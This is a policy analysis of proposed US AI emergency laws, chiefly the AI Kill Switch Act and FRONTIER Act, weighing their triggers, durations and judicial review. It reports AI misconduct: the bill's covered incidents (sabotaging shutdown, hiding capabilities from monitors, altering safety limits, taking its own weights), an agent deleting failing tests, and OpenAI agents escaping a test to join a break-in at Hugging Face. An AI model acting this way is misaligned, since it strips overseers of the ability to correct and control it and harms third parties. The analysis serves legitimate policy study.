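Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. According to Anadolu Agency, the companies would carry out the orders themselves, and officials would have no direct access to their servers.

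The bill covers a company only if it meets three conditions:

- Developing its AI system took computing power worth more than $100 million at current US cloud prices.
- The company offers the system to others, for example as an online service.
- It earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, would update these definitions within 90 days and then every year. Updates would probably be necessary because the revenue condition seems to miss new models. Anthropic released Fable in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. On a literal reading, the bill could not have covered Fable before January 2027. A court might instead count the revenue from all of a company's models together.

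The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

1. The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
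4. It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario and gives examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights.

An outsider could check the second of these by counting deaths and losses. The fourth is much looser. If an agent was told to fix a program and deleted the tests the program was failing, an official could call that an unintended goal, even though nobody was in danger.

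The trigger is also narrow in that the incident must already have happened, so a credible warning of a disaster would not be enough. The bill does little about people who misuse a model. Lieu cited the cyber abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a reason for new law, according to Anadolu Agency, but the jailbreak behind the June order would probably not have counted as a covered incident, because the model did what a user asked and nobody reported any deaths or damage.

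An order must be proportionate to the incident. The bill's steps range from slowing the system or limiting access to it, to disabling one capability or suspending the system, to shutting it down. The bill also mentions moving users to a backup or an earlier version, which could ease the business continuity concern raised in TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). But the bill only requires CISA to consider these steps when it writes its rules, so the final rules might omit some.

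The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could be fined $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for breaking the bill's other rules. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, so it could not treat the larger fine as a business expense.

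A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The same court took 200 days to decide Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon.

Orders under the bill would not expire. Neither Congress nor a court would have to confirm them, and the Secretary would have no duty to lift an order when the danger ends. Congress would receive a report, but the bill sets no deadline for it.

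Supporters mostly argue that nobody can stop a rogue model without a working off switch. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said no current law guarantees that the biggest developers have one, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu thinks companies that can stop their agents will win more customers. These are good reasons to require companies to maintain a switch, but they do not explain why a government order to use it should have no end date.

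The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. By 5 October, the bill tracker PolicyRisk listed at least eleven cosponsors, two of them Republicans. On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. He wants the bill passed before the new Congress meets.

### Would the bill have covered the break-in at Hugging Face?

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover a similar incident. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began inside an OpenAI test. (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.) The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, but one of the models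 involved was unreleased.

Homeland Security could reasonably argue that the testing exclusion does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment" and OpenAI had lost control of the environment once its agents reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that the test was still running and that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define. The government would have more difficulty with the unreleased model, since a company earns no revenue from a product it has not sold.

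The timing may explain the gap. A copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so the drafters had probably written most of the text before they heard about the intrusion.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers provoke their models into misbehaving to learn how they fail, and they would do this less if every successful test could lead to an emergency order. Congress could protect this testing by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

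Even a bill without this gap would have done little in July, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. On 20 July OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, so its report could have arrived as late as 4 August, six days after the company stopped the last of the models.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the other emergency power into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill numbered H.R. 9925. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Much of the bill concerns routine oversight, such as published safety plans, yearly audits and incident reports.

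The emergency power covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It applies regardless of the developer's revenue and extends to training and internal use, so it could have applied to OpenAI's unreleased model.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to an incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as California's SB 53. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

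The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster itself is years away, so the word "imminent" limits the Secretary less than it seems to. The Secretary could say that a model that might help someone build a weapon three years from now presents a risk today. A judge might insist on the everyday meaning of "imminent", but the drafters could have avoided the problem by requiring that the harm be likely within a stated time.

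An order would develop in stages:

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues an order that lasts at most 45 days. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time.
2. **Hearing.** The company has 10 days to ask for one, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to share the evidence and justify the order, but also appoints any hearing officer and makes the final decision.
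3. **Final order.** The Secretary makes a written finding and issues an order that lasts 90 days.
4. **Renewal.** The Secretary can renew the order for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but must make a new finding each time on the current facts.

These rules would correct several faults in the June order. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the company met those conditions or the imminent risk passed. Commerce could restrict particular uses or users instead of the whole model. It could not issue a second provisional order against similar activity unless the facts had materially changed, so officials could not restart the 45 days at will.

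The limits on courts are the bill's most troubling feature. No court could review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The table shows what this would have meant if Commerce had used the bill against Anthropic in June.

| Date | What the FRONTIER Act would provide |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The provisional order takes effect when Anthropic receives it. |
| 15 June | Four committees of Congress have a copy by this date. |
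| 22 June | Anthropic's last day to ask for a hearing. |
| 22 July | The Secretary's deadline for deciding, if Anthropic asked on the last day. |
| 27 July | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it. Anthropic can ask a court to review a final order. |
| 25 October | A final order issued on 27 July lapses, unless the Secretary renews it. |

Commerce lifted the real order on 30 June, so no judge could have reviewed it under this timetable. The public might not have seen it either, because the Secretary has to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

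The bill allows claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority violates the Constitution. It is unclear whether a company could also claim that officials had used a valid power to punish it for its speech. Anthropic won with that argument against the Pentagon in California.

The federal district court in Washington can set aside the Secretary's final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, and must set a timetable within 10 days of receiving the case. Violating an order could bring a civil penalty of $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

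The bill also tries to stop officials from evading a strict emergency law by using a looser one. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies could ignore an order that broke this rule, and could sue, though customers like Legion LegalTech would not get this new right to sue. The rule would block another export-control order like the one in June if the government gave catastrophic risk as its reason, but Commerce might give a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

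If Congress passed both bills, this clause might also block some orders under the AI Kill Switch Act, which does not mention section 8. Homeland Security would have to argue that it was responding to a past incident rather than an imminent risk.

The largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire an independent verifier licensed by the government. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would then know about the risk but could still decide not to act.

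The main public dispute is over state regulation. The bill bars states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says a national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, had objected that the sponsors' earlier draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Lieu also opposes a ceiling.

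Trahan seems to have accepted part of the criticism. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November she published an outline that would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one, but a week later there was still no matching bill text. It is uncertain whether Obernolte will support the change. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

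### The ban on superintelligence

The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would regulate AI development without creating an emergency power. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development. The pause would last until a new federal department was running and had set safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

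An ordinary law suits a long pause better than an emergency order does. This pause would not need a president willing to start it, although the government would still have to enforce it.

Ending the pause would be less straightforward. A president who liked it could prolong it by leaving the new department understaffed, and one who disliked it could end it early by rushing out weak rules. The summary mentions no final date and no later vote in Congress. If the department never finished its work, ending the pause would take a new law, so a pause that Congress expected to last a year could continue for many.

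The definitions matter because the penalties are severe. Individuals could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. The summary counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The press release, which the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, instead describes AI that exceeds people in most areas. A developer could reasonably worry that a model already on sale meets the summary's definition, even if it doesn't meet the press release's.

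The bill would also ban "precursor" abilities, including deceiving people and helping to design biological weapons. Casar says it would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will produce medical breakthroughs.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Steinhauser praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but preferred a more measured approach. Casar acknowledged that other critics don't want the United States to pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek one, but the American pause would take effect whether or not one is reached.

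Sanders plans to reintroduce the stalled bill in January. The new Democratic majorities may give it a hearing, but Trump opposes even lighter regulation and could veto it.

### Proposals for the states, and for drafting in advance

A governor could declare an AI emergency before Congress passes any of these bills. In October 2026 the Cato Institute proposed four changes to state emergency laws:

1. **An independent technical trigger.** Someone with technical expertise, outside the governor's control, must confirm the danger.
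2. **An approval deadline.** The emergency ends unless the legislature approves it within a set time, such as 14 days.
3. **A fixed duration.** The emergency has an end date, and each renewal needs a new vote and new evidence.
4. **A closed list of powers.** The governor can do only what the law lists.

The closed list would limit the broad powers that many state laws now give governors. It might omit a power that a crisis requires, but the legislature would have to meet within 14 days and could add it then. An omission would matter most in the first few days, so the list should at least include disconnecting infected machines and preserving logs.

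The FRONTIER Act could make an independent trigger hard to use because it would stop states from requiring developers to give outsiders access to models or test results to assess catastrophic risk. A state's experts might then have to judge a model using only what its developer chose to show them. Trahan's proposed change might solve this, depending on its wording.

A governor in Ohio would also have little authority over a data centre in Virginia, and rogue AI agents can cross state lines in seconds. State laws would work best where the developer or the infected machines are in the state, as many would be in California.

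Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, a London think tank, want governments to prepare crisis measures in advance. Legislators can then hear objections and correct mistakes such as the gap over structured testing. A member of Congress reading the AI Kill Switch Act on the night of an attack would probably have missed a phrase buried in its definitions. But a plan written years ahead may be out of date when a crisis comes, so a government would need to revise and rehearse it.

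The idea predates the incidents of 2026. In a 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department, Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, asked Congress to give a new AI regulator emergency powers and to define those powers in law. The report did not represent the department's views.

### Which constitutional devices do the proposals use?

The table compares the three bills with Cato's reforms.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Sanders–Casar bill | Cato's state reforms |
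|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A covered incident that has already happened outside testing | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | None, because the pause begins by law | A danger confirmed by independent experts |
| **Decision-maker** | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Congress, then a new department | Governor, subject to the experts and the legislature |
| **Powers** | Slow, restrict or shut down a company's system | Suspend or restrict training, release or internal use of named models | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced development, approve later releases | A closed list |
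| **Duration** | No limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Permanent ban; pause until the department sets rules | Fixed, with new evidence for renewal |
| **Legislative role** | Receives a report | Committees receive each order within three days, but do not vote | Passes the law; the summary mentions no later vote | Must approve within a period such as 14 days |
| **Court review** | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days | Generally none until a final order, then the district court in Washington | The summary mentions no special route | Not among the four reforms |

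Both federal emergency bills give an official a fairly narrow task, as Rome gave its dictators, and neither lets that official govern the country. But unlike Rome, they let the same official declare an emergency and act on it. The Secretary decides whether the trigger has occurred, issues the order and hears the company's first appeal. The FRONTIER Act's independent verifiers can start the process but have no power to stop it.

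Only the FRONTIER Act puts an expiry date on emergency orders. Its renewal rules are stricter than those of the National Emergencies Act, because orders need a new finding every 90 days to stay in force, but the official who holds the power still decides whether to renew them. Neither bill puts an expiry date on the emergency powers themselves, so these could stay in force for decades, like the 1934 power over radio stations.

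Only Cato would require the legislature to approve an emergency. Under the two federal bills, Congress would have to pass a law, probably over a veto, to end an order the president wanted to keep. None of the proposals uses a supermajority escalator, which would require larger legislative majorities for successive extensions. The omission matters little for an order lasting a few weeks, but the Secretary of Commerce could renew an order against the same model for years without a vote in Congress.

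Neither federal bill provides for a vote on whether to excuse officials who exceed their powers. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to addressing such conduct, because it would let companies disregard an unauthorised order. This would protect a company confident enough to refuse, but one that depends on federal contracts might obey anyway.

The two emergency bills would also do little in the runaway-agent case. A Homeland Security order would go to the company that offers the model, but that company may have no control over copies on hijacked machines. A Commerce order would also bind anyone who knowingly helps the developer carry on the forbidden activity. That could include its cloud provider, but probably not a stranger whose server the agents had taken over.

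Neither bill stops the government from using a model it has ordered a company to switch off. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the company to preserve the model's weights but does not forbid officials from asking for a copy. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so a Secretary could halt a private laboratory's training run while a government laboratory continued a similar one.
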